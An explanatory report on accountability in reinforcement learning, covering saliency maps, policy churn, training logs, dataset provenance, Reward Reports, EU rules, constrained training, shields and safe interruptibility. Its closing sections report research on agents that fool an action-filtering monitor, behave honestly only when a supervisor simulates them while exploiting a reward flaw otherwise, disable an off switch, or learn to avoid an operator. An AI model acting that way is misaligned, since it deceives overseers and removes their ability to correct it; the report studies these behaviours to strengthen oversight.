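It is easy to turn the maps into stories about an agent's strategy. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. A map that highlights the area around the tunnel seems to confirm this.

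*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour rather than only describing where it was looking. Only three of the 46 had additional experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by moving objects directly in modified versions of the games. If the Breakout agent aims at tunnels, the glow should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the glow faded when they moved the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. Perhaps an agent that keeps digging in the same place never needs a general concept of a tunnel, but the experiment did not test this explanation. If so, training on more varied layouts might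 produce features closer to the ones people have in mind.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's own character. The agent played worse when Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, so the score did affect its behaviour. Yet under all four of their changes to the score, its brightness followed almost the same course as in normal play. The map highlighted a relevant feature but was little help in predicting what would happen if that feature changed.

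The third story was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because they looked brighter on the map. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed little relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect either. In this case, observers had largely imagined even the pattern they were trying to explain.

These tests cover two games and one type of agent, and Atrey and colleagues picked hypotheses that looked interesting, so we can't infer from the results how often saliency maps mislead people. The results do support the paper's recommendation to use the maps to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by changing the game.

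### Whether people can use the explanations

An accurate explanation can still be unhelpful. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

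| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

When people were shown the saliency map, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from the parts the network uses. The reward descriptions did well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, since it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other three goals, people's accuracy was close to chance.

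The comparison somewhat disadvantages saliency maps and next-action statements, which explain a single decision rather than a long-term goal. It also doesn't separate the effect of content from that of format, because only the best method used video. These problems do less to explain why people were often overconfident and why their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With next-action statements, more confident answers were less accurate.

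A survey that measures only whether an explanation seems clear could therefore favour one that misleads people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a stronger design for chess advice, giving some users no explanation, some a placebo and some an explanation they can act on. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's next action from a readable policy, and a separate task measures their trust.

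User studies are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring interpretability by how much time and memory a policy needs to run. This makes it practical to compare hundreds of policies, but a program that runs quickly may still confuse its readers, and only tests with people can show whether it does.

The method that did best in Ms. Pacman also complicates the case for ignoring the training data, because its videos came from training. It needs a stored record of past behaviour, and an old clip may show choices the current policy would not make.

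### Explanations outside familiar states

Every method above relies on a set of states. A tree learns from the states in its training data, a summary shows trajectories from particular runs, and a component Q-value depends on the situations in which the system learned it. If the robot later works in a different building, the explanation may no longer describe the robot's behavior, even if its policy has not changed.

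Tests on recorded data can miss such failures. The 2026 study of multi-agent policies measures how often its trees choose the same action as the networks on 20,000 held-out examples. A high score would not rule out the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described, because the tree's actions don't affect which states it is tested on.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example with a pole balanced on a moving cart. On identical recorded states, the tree chose forces close to the network's. But when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between a few fixed forces, and the pole swung back and forth between two angles. The network had held the pole almost upright with smooth movements. Both kept it from falling, but the difference would matter to an engineer worried about wear on the motor.

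Saliency maps can have this problem even when the game is familiar. Blurring a patch or masking an object produces a picture the game would never display. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output may not be meaningful for such pictures, so the map may partly record how the network reacts to damaged images.

### Policy churn

An explanation can also go out of date while training continues. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how fast this might happen in systems that learn to play Atari games with a Q-function. They compared the network before and after a single update, on states from the replay buffer, and counted the states in which the action with the highest Q-value had changed.

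In a typical run, one update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The average was about 9% for one system and 6% for another with a very different design. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, it was still around 5%. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000, compared with a measured result of about one.

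At a rate of 10% per update, the preferred action in an average state changes a million times over ten million updates. These games have at most 18 actions, so the policy must keep returning to actions it preferred before. Ten updates therefore don't necessarily make an explanation completely obsolete. Many changes also happen where two actions have nearly equal values, and a training method that widened the gaps between action values substantially reduced the churn. An explanation of the agent's choice in such a state could become wrong after one update with little effect on the agent's score, while a broader account of its strategy might stay accurate much longer.

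Schaul and colleagues found that policy churn stayed high even when they fixed the data distribution, but fell sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. They think the most likely cause is the combination of deep networks and noisy updates.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, explain the mechanism with the same product of gradients that TracIn uses. If the system updates its Q-value for action a in state s, its Q-value for another action ā in another state s̄ changes by approximately

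η δ(s, a) ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)

where δ is the error that the update tries to correct. The parameters are shared, so correcting one estimate changes many others. Tang and Berseth found churn in PPO and other methods that train a separate policy network too. PPO's limit on policy changes covers only the states in the current batch, so the policy may move further elsewhere.

Churn also affects the data, because a system whose preferences keep changing will try many actions even without deliberate exploration. Schaul and colleagues removed the random exploratory actions from one system, and it still learned well in many games. When they also reduced churn by letting an older copy of the network choose the actions, performance collapsed in most games.

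Churn helps exploration, but exploration needs much less of it than ordinary training produces. The system kept most of the benefit when the copy that chose its actions was updated only about once every 1,000 training steps. Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's output on a separate batch of states while the network learns from the main batch. It reduced churn and usually improved performance. With PPO networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the average return of a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,000 to 4,900. In offline training on six maze tasks, penalising changes in the policy improved five scores and lowered one.

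Tang and Berseth measured churn and reward, and did not test whether explanations stayed accurate for longer. Less churn should help, but the policy will still change as it learns. To explain a decision made last week, an engineer needs the version of the policy that made it, because the current version may prefer a different action in the same state.

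## Recording and documenting the learning loop

Each update overwrites the policy, so an engineer can go back to last week's version only if someone saved a copy. Purely on-policy training also discards its data soon after using them. Much of the work on attribution and explanation tries to reconstruct what happened during training, and some of it would be unnecessary if the developers had kept records at the time.

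In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) make a legal case for better records. They take accountability to mean establishing who is responsible for an event and who must explain it, which may not require understanding how a model works internally. The law more often requires information about which organisations took part, what they did with the data and what the risks were. But data become hard to follow once they pass between programs or companies. A faulty sensor might cause problems several systems away, and without a record of the data flow, nobody would connect the two.

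Suppose the walking robot starts falling on a Tuesday, and the log shows that a supplier changed the sensor software on Monday night. Investigators then have one strong lead, which they can test by reinstalling the old version. A saliency map of the robot's camera image could instead suggest a dozen theories. Both sides in a dispute can also consult the same log, whereas an influence score depends on the method and training round the analyst chose.

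Singh and colleagues present records as a complement to research on explaining algorithms, which seems right. A perfect log could show that the video app began to favour cooking videos after a particular batch of rollouts, but someone would still have to work out which of those rollouts caused the change.

### What a usable record holds

Most logs contain the situation, the action and the reward. An investigator needs several other things as well.

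| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Situation | To see what the policy could observe when it acted |
| Action | To know what the policy chose, before anyone overrode it |
| Action probability | To recognise random trials and to estimate how other policies would have done |
| Reward and its source | To know whether a user, a reward model or a checker supplied the number |
| Policy version | To run the policy that made the decision |
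| Environment version | To distinguish a change in the policy from a change around it |
| Random seed | To reproduce the chance choices |
| Filtering | To know which of the collected data trained the policy |

People easily forget the last field. In the toxicity experiment described earlier, influence-based filtering removed about half the data in each round, so a log of everything the model wrote would be a poor record of what it learned from.

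*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that recorded most of these fields. The system chose content for websites, including the news stories on the MSN homepage, and learned from clicks. It treated each choice as a separate decision with its own reward, which is simpler than learning from long rollouts.

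When the service made a choice, it immediately logged the situation, the action and the probability of choosing it under an event number. Any click arrived later by another route, and the service used the number to match it to the decision. The service held every record for a fixed time before training on it, which was ten minutes for MSN. Otherwise, articles that attract quick clicks would have looked better than articles that people take longer to open.

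The service also recorded which policy made each decision. It generated its random choices from the event number, so the same number always led to the same draw. The training program saved the order in which it processed events, as well as changes such as learning-rate resets. Engineers could therefore repeat a run offline and look for where it first departed from the original. This helped them trace a poor MSN model to a bug in the learning software. They had not tested the method with training spread across several machines. Whether records are enough to repeat learning in general is a separate problem.

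Agarwal and colleagues also measured the effect of bad logging. They took a day of MSN data, introduced the kinds of errors they had seen in practice, and trained a policy on the result. They then compared the policy's estimated performance on the damaged data with that on later, undamaged data. With correct logs, the two estimates were within 5% of each other.

One of the errors came from MSN's editors, who sometimes replaced the policy's choice by putting a breaking story in the top position. Many systems would log the editors' story with the probability of the story the policy had chosen. When Agarwal and colleagues overrode 10% of the actions in this way, the estimates differed by a factor of 3. When they changed the browsing history in 20% of the records, the estimates differed by a factor of only 1.2. The largest discrepancy, a factor of 8.7, appeared when the log included the chosen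 action among the inputs, so the policy could learn from information it would not have when deciding.

These errors were simulated in one company's data, and the service's own developers ran the test, so the exact factors may not hold elsewhere. Such logs are still worrying because they would look normal. Every row has a plausible story, click and probability, and only someone who knew about the editors would think to check whether the three belong together.

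### Why action probabilities matter

Suppose the video app can show option A or option B to two groups of 500 people. It has learned that group 1 likes B, so it shows B to 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. B's click rate is 0.3 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2. The operator wants to know what the click rate would be if everyone saw B.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw B | 450 | 50 | 500 |
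| Clicks on B | 135 | 5 | 140 |
| Clicks divided by action probability | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The raw average is 140 ÷ 500 = 0.28. This is too high because nine out of ten people who saw B came from the group that likes it. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each reward by the probability of the action that produced it. Only one person in ten in group 2 saw B, so each click from that group counts ten times. The weighted total is 200 clicks for 1,000 people, which gives the true rate of 0.2.

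For any policy π that picks one action in each situation, the estimate is

V(π) = (1/N) × Σₜ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} × rₜ / pₜ

where N is the number of logged decisions, and xₜ, aₜ, rₜ and pₜ are the situation, action, reward and action probability of decision t. The term 1{…} equals 1 if π would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. In the example, π always shows B, so the sum skips everyone who saw A.

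An analyst who knew about the two groups could average 0.3 and 0.1. But the MSN data described each article and reader with about 1,000 features, so few situations were alike enough to group. If the log includes the action probabilities, the analyst doesn't need to find the groups.

The operator can also use one log to evaluate many policies that never ran. Complex, a media company that used the Decision Service, collected data with a simple ε-greedy rule. Engineers then tested other learning settings on that log, without another live experiment, and found some with higher estimated click rates. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that a log large enough for 21 live comparisons could be used to evaluate a billion policies.

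### Where weighting fails

All this depends on the policy having tried the relevant actions. If the app had never shown B to group 2, the weighted estimate would be 150 ÷ 1,000 = 0.15 even if everyone in group 2 loved B, because the log would contain nothing about their response. The two-option system from the start of this report has the same problem. After A failed and B succeeded, A had no chance of being chosen for the third try, so weighting that log would not remove its bias.

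Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose the app showed B to only 0.2% of group 2, which is one person. If that person clicks, the click counts 500 times and the estimate is 0.65. If not, the estimate is 0.15. The estimates would still average 0.2 over many repetitions, but no single run would come close to it. In Agarwal and colleagues' error bound, the uncertainty grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability, so making that probability 100 times smaller makes the uncertainty about ten times larger unless the operator collects more data.

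Long rollouts make this much worse. To weight a whole rollout, an analyst has to multiply the probabilities of all its actions. If each of 20 actions had a probability of 0.5, the rollout would have a probability of about one in a million, and its reward would count about a million times. Weighting works best for single decisions, like choosing a headline, and becomes impractical for a robot that makes thousands of small movements.

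An estimate made from a log describes the period when the log was recorded. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and left it unchanged. On the second day it achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%. News goes out of date unusually fast, but any log of human behaviour will become outdated to some extent.

### Shared formats for episodes

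Researchers who share data need a common log format, and Ramos, Girgin and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *RLDS*. It stores data as episodes (also called rollouts), which are made up of steps. Each step contains an observation, an action, a reward and a discount (the weight given to later rewards). Other fields mark the first and last steps and show whether the environment had actually reached an end state. Google Research's *RLDS*, a shorter account of the project, recommends recording everything the interaction produces, without guessing how people will use the data later.

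An RLDS file can also hold custom information about the environment or the model. Researchers could record action probabilities and policy versions there, but this is optional. A dataset can therefore follow the format and still lack the action probabilities needed for inverse-probability weighting.

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) presents a later format that does much more to preserve the environment. Each dataset can store the environment's specification, the random seeds, any modifications to the environment and the exact software versions. The need for this became clear with D4RL, the most widely used collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Its creators did not store these details, and the simulators it relied on were no longer maintained, so Younis and colleagues had to regenerate the data with newer software. The new datasets differ from the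 originals.

Minari stores the name of the algorithm that produced the data and a link to the code. Rerunning an episode from its seed also requires the policy that chose the actions, but the standard episode fields don't include a policy version or action probabilities. An optional field can hold them, as in RLDS.

Recent robot datasets fill some of these gaps. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a collection of 3,718 episodes on real robots, records which saved version of the policy produced each rollout. It also keeps failures, which account for 2,288 of the 3,118 policy rollouts. The reward is 1 for a clean success and 0 for anything else, so a clumsy success earns the same reward as a complete failure. A separate label distinguishes the two, and a later user could define a new reward from it.

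*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of 1,200 demonstrations with a simulated humanoid, stores a snapshot of the simulator's full starting state as well as a seed. In a test on one demonstration, 20 replays from the snapshot were identical at every step. Exact replay is possible only in a simulator, because nobody can save the full state of a physical setting such as a kitchen.

A dataset can have well-chosen fields and still be misleading. The built-in description of the reward in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), another robot dataset, implies a single reward of 1 at the end of each demonstration, but the stored rewards vary from step to step. Although the paper warns readers about this, someone who only downloads the files could easily train on a reward they have misunderstood.

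### Records in language-model training

Training a language model produces many of these fields automatically. PPO limits how far an update moves the policy by comparing the probability that the new policy gives to a piece of text with the probability under the policy that wrote it. GRPO usually does the same. The software therefore has the action probabilities during training, and keeping them mainly requires storage.

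Public datasets for RLVR mostly contain questions and reference answers. The model writes the rest of the training data, its rollouts, and these differ from model to model. Published accounts of training tend to describe how the model generated its rollouts. For instance, *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names the checker and lists the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question (eight) and the number of training steps. Another laboratory could use these settings to run similar training, but not to look up the answers from which a particular model learned a bad habit.

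Even the questions are hard to trace. Developers build new datasets by filtering, rewriting and merging old ones, often without saying where each question came from. Huang and colleagues call such datasets "openly-closed", because anyone can download them but their origins remain obscure. They developed a method called ATLAS to find the atomic source of each question, meaning the book, website or competition where someone first collected or wrote it:

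1. They gather RLVR datasets and the older collections behind them. They inspect 30 to 50 examples from each by hand and convert all the questions and answers to a common form.
2. A program computes a short fingerprint of each question and goes through the datasets in order of release. If a fingerprint has appeared before, the program links the question to the earlier dataset.
3. For the remaining questions, the program finds older ones with a similar meaning, and the researchers check each proposed match.
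4. If more than 1% of the questions still have no source, the researchers look for missing datasets and repeat the process.

The third step is necessary because changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. For example, one problem in the training set DeepScaleR differs from a problem in the test set MATH-500 only in minor formatting, so a search for exact copies would miss it.

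ATLAS traced more than 99.7% of 1,450,827 questions to 20 atomic sources. The two largest, a set of school problems and a set of olympiad problems, account for 44% of the total. Sources that Huang and colleagues classify as synthetic or weakly synthetic supply another 31%. Most of the RLVR datasets are variations on the same few collections, and few added new questions. Two models trained on differently named datasets may therefore have trained on many of the same problems, and an error in one old collection can affect many models.

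### Test questions in the training data

Huang and colleagues also compared the training questions with 14 mathematics benchmarks used to compare models. They found 36,148 leaks, where a training question closely matched a test question. Some datasets included entire benchmarks, such as Omni-MATH and HARP. The true number of leaks is probably higher, because the count includes only pairs that were at least 90% similar, and the researchers saw many more apparent leaks at around 80%.

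Leakage could make a model look better at mathematics than it is. To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on two datasets, with and without the leaked questions. But average scores rose slightly when they removed the leaks. The gains ranged from 0.2 points (29.4 to 29.6) for the 8-billion-parameter model on a dataset called DAPO to 1.7 points (24.4 to 26.1) for the same model on DeepScaleR. The smallest gain may be noise, since another table gives 29.3 for what appears to be the same combination.

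Huang and colleagues suggest that the leaked questions were a poor training signal. They also warn that models trained on contaminated data may partly be reproducing memorized answers. This is possible, but if memorization had raised these scores much, removing the leaked questions should have lowered them. The stronger reason to remove test questions is that nobody can tell in advance when they will distort a result.

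Once the sources are known, researchers can also compare their effects. Huang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small model on each source. The model scored 48.4% on MATH-500 before training, 57.8% after training on the olympiad problems, and 25.9% after training on GSM8K, which is separate from the large set of school problems above and much smaller. These effects were measured rather than estimated, but a source that does harm alone might still be useful in a mixture.

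ATLAS depends heavily on manual work. The researchers had to read old papers to work out which collection had copied which, and some of the papers and datasets have disappeared. They could follow only a few branches back to about 2014. If each developer had recorded the source of every question, most of this work would have been unnecessary.

### Reward Reports

A log can show that the video app's reward changed on 3 May, but not why the company changed it, who objected or what the company expected to happen. Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to record this information. Existing documents, such as model cards, describe a model at one point in time. A Reward Report is meant to be revised throughout the system's life, at set intervals or after particular events.

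| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates for which the reward applies, and a contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, what explanations they get, and how they can contest a decision |
| Implementation | The reward, algorithm, environment, measurements and flow of data |
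| Evaluation | Tests before release, and how far they predict behaviour in use |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, and a changelog |

The changelog records each update, the reason for it and what the developers have learned since the previous version. For the video app, the company might write that it added a penalty for complaints after users reported violent videos, and that it will check in three months whether people have merely stopped complaining. In the implementation section, designers are also asked to name the effects they left out of the system's formal description, which for the video app might include changes in what video makers produce.

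Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommendation service MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could vote each of its messages up or down, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later training.

The BlenderBot report is most useful for the gaps it reveals. Meta's documents did not give a timetable for retraining or explain how it would combine users' votes with labels from paid workers. The report's entry on how the system measured its rewards is blank. Users could vote against a message or write to the project's public code page, but they had no direct way to contest the chatbot's behaviour. Some gaps remained even though the BlenderBot team helped Gilbert and colleagues with the report.

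There is little evidence that companies have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public repository for reports and invite contributions, but the four examples are demonstrations by researchers. They don't show whether a company would keep a report up to date for years, and this continued updating is the main difference between a Reward Report and a model card. The template also relies on honest answers. A company could technically complete the form by writing that it changed the reward "to improve user experience."

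### Legal duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

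The Act specifies the contents of a log in detail only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, Article 12 does not mention action probabilities, policy versions or random seeds, so a log could probably comply and still lack the information needed for inverse-probability weighting. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a system that keeps learning, because a learned behaviour may persist long after the log of the experiences that produced it has been deleted.

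Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. Article 43 gives providers a reason to document planned changes, because changes described in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications and so do not require a new assessment.

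These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Providers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, must also publish a summary of their training content under Article 53. The European Commission's template has a section for user data and another for synthetic data, where providers name the models that generated it. Rollouts from a model's own training seem to belong in the synthetic data section, since a model wrote them and the provider trained on them. But a provider can complete the template without describing the reward, the filtering or the sequence of policy versions, so readers would learn that the model trained on its own output but little about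 what it learned from that output.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether they used synthetic data generation or use it continuously. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data that share some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. This definition fits a program that creates fictional patients from real medical records. It fits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards less well, because a model's answers to mathematics problems are not supposed to resemble the problems. One developer might report its rollouts as synthetic data while another leaves them out, and both could defend their reading of the law.

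## Restricting exploration and keeping human intervention possible

A log helps people understand a robot's fall after it happens, but the operator of a robot that works near a staircase would rather it never tried the stairs. She can keep it off them without knowing anything about its network, as long as she knows which outcomes are unacceptable and has some way of preventing them.

The main argument for restricting the learning loop is that explanations take time and may be wrong, while a system can do harm on its first day. A restriction also changes the training data. A robot that can't reach the stairs produces no rollouts in which it ran down them, got lucky and earned a reward, so nobody has to trace a dangerous habit back to those rollouts. Lambert and colleagues urged caution because reinforcement learning was moving from games into applications such as nuclear fusion, even though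 people can often exploit weaknesses in its policies.

Offline reinforcement learning is the strictest version, but developers who want a system to keep learning from its own actions need something looser.

### A limit on average cost

In constrained training, the designer defines a cost as well as a reward. For the robot, each fall might cost 1. The algorithm then looks for the policy π that solves

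maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over rollouts, r is the reward, c is the cost, γ is the discount that gives later steps less weight, and d is the highest average cost the designer will accept.

A common method trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d. The designer therefore only has to state how many falls she can tolerate, rather than guess how many metres of walking are worth one fall.

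However, the limit applies to an average. If d allows one unit of damage per run, a policy that does no damage in 99 runs and 100 units in the next still meets the limit. A designer can instead limit the average damage over the worst 5% of runs, but the algorithm then needs many more runs to measure that average, because only 5% of them count toward it.

The formula doesn't protect the early stages of training either, because it only describes the policy that training should end with. The robot has to fall to learn which movements cause falls, and the formula doesn't limit how often it falls along the way. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reduces this problem by restricting each update so that every new policy, not only the last one, should come close to satisfying the limit. The guarantee is approximate and still concerns the average.

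### Shields

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action that would break a safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build shields automatically from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. Blocking a robot's last step before the stairs doesn't help if it is already walking too fast to stop, so the shield must look ahead and prevent it from reaching that speed.

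A shield protects every step from the start of training, as long as its model is right. If the stopping distance in the model is half a metre, but the floor has just been mopped and the robot slides further, the shield will allow an unsafe step.

A shield also creates a problem for the learning algorithm. Suppose the robot proposes to step forward at the top of the stairs, the shield makes it stop, and the robot receives a small reward for staying upright. What the robot learns depends on how the software records this event.

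| What the training data contain | What the learner infers |
|---|---|
| "Forward", with the reward for stopping | Stepping forward here is as good as stopping |
| "Stop", with its reward | Stopping earns this reward, and stepping forward is still untested |
| "Stop" with its reward, and "forward" with a penalty | Proposing to step forward here is bad |

The mistake in the top row does no harm while the shield is on, but if someone removes the shield, the robot may walk off the edge. Recording only "stop" avoids this mistake, but an algorithm that uses action probabilities can then repeat the error in the MSN logs, which paired the editors' story with the probability of the policy's choice. A penalty at least discourages the dangerous proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even this does not guarantee that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after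 training.

Another drawback of penalties is that the system can escape them by getting past the check. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a neural network filtered an agent's actions and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the network.

Restrictions also remove opportunities to learn. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied language-model agents that had to decide when to give up on a familiar action that kept failing. Reinforcement learning usually moved their decisions towards the best policy. But when the researchers made switching rare in the models' earlier training text, reinforcement learning did not discover it and made it even rarer. A shield that blocks useful actions along with harmful ones would leave the algorithm with the same lack of successes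 to reward, though the experiment did not include a shield.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling suits this approach because engineers already know the safe ranges for temperature and pressure. Google's data centres first used a system that only recommended settings, which operators could accept or reject. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the equipment directly.

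Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose settings that should save energy within the safety constraints. It discarded actions if its predictions of their effects were too uncertain. The data centre's own control software then checked the instructions again before carrying them out. If the system broke a constraint, control passed smoothly to ordinary rules, and operators could take over at any time.

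The operators also gave the system a narrower range than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. Even so, Gamble and Gao reported average savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch, based on the company's own figures.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other facilities. Learning from the existing records was one of the difficulties, because a building that has followed the same rules for years has little data on any other way of running it. The system must either stay close to the old rules or try something new in an occupied building.

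These safeguards work partly because the harm is easy to measure and temperatures change slowly enough for a backup to take over. A safe range for what a language model does with a computer is much harder to define.

### When interventions become training data

If the system is still learning, a human intervention changes the rewards it receives, so it can change what the system learns. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, worth 10, or route B, worth 7. An operator stops the robot midway on half of its route A trips, and a stopped trip is worth 0.

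At the halfway point, going on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. To learn the value of setting out on route A, the robot has to combine these numbers. Two standard algorithms do this differently. Leaving out discounting, they move the value of an action towards

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action actually taken

Q-learning: r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the best action available in the next state

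Sarsa uses 10 on half the trips and 0 on the other half, so it values route A at 5 and chooses route B. It has learned to avoid the operator even though it has no representation of the operator. Q-learning uses 10 every time, because continuing remains the best action at the halfway point even when the operator prevents it. It keeps choosing route A and earns only 5 per trip on average.

Whether this is a fault depends on the operator's plans. If she is there only during training, Q-learning has found the better route to use afterward. If she will always be there, the robot gives up 2 points per trip, but that loss may be acceptable because the robot doesn't avoid her.

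In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong formally defined this idea in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, even when it is interrupted. They proved that Q-learning already has this property. Sarsa gains it if its update uses the action the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

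Langlois and Everitt extended the result to almost any change between the action a policy chooses and the action that is carried out, including changes caused by shields, damaged motors and supervisors who inspect the policy itself. In the proof for Q-learning, the equation contains the reward, the environment's response to each action and the best next action. It doesn't include the chance that someone will change the action, so the solution can't depend on that chance.

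The proof assumes that the software records the action actually taken. If it records "go on" for a trip on which the operator stopped the robot, the value of going on falls to 5, and Q-learning learns to avoid her too. Training must therefore use the imposed action, but an investigator needs to see the proposed one as well, so it is best to log both and label them.

The guarantee also requires the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the operator stopped every trip on route A, the robot would never find out what lay beyond her. Random exploration would not help, because she would override the random actions too. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover systems that store a separate value for each state and action. In a neural network, learning that stopping is worth 0 can also change the estimate for going on, through the same shared parameters that cause policy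 churn.

### Behaviour under supervision

Langlois and Everitt tested what happens when a supervisor checks a policy in simulation before letting it act. The agent could choose a simulated task or a real one, and in each it could complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 points in the simulated task and 2 in the real one, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Whenever the agent entered the real task, the supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw during this check, the supervisor ended the real task with a 3-point penalty. The environment gave the agent the task it had not chosen 10% of the time so that it would see both.

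Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, the two versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Chosen task | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
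| Q-learning, and Sarsa using its own policy's next action | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa using the action actually taken | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving well in the simulation and badly in reality. It learned to deceive the supervisor because policies that did so received more reward, not because anyone programmed it to. Q-learning did worst, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its constant attempts to exploit the flaw show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

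Ignoring interventions is a disadvantage in other situations. In one small grid world, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with ordinary Sarsa or the evolution strategy disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Each algorithm handled the operator's override and the random movements in the same way, as cases in which the agent's chosen action was not carried out. A designer can make an algorithm treat the two cases differently by recording the intended action for the whisky and the executed action for the switch, but must know in advance which changes the agent should learn from.

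Langlois and Everitt did not analyse PPO or GRPO. Both algorithms assign credit according to the rewards that follow in real rollouts, so an interruption that lowers the reward should make the actions that led to it less likely, much as Sarsa lowered the value of route A. Developers could leave interrupted rollouts out of the training data, which would restore the average for route A to 10 in the delivery example. But a monitor that looks for cheating does not interrupt at random. If developers remove the rollouts it catches, those with undetected cheating stay in the data and keep their rewards.

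Interruptibility is also a narrow goal. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes it as one part of corrigibility, the aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct the mistakes they made in building it. A robot that never learns to avoid its off switch could still do serious harm before anyone presses the switch.

### Fewer policies to review

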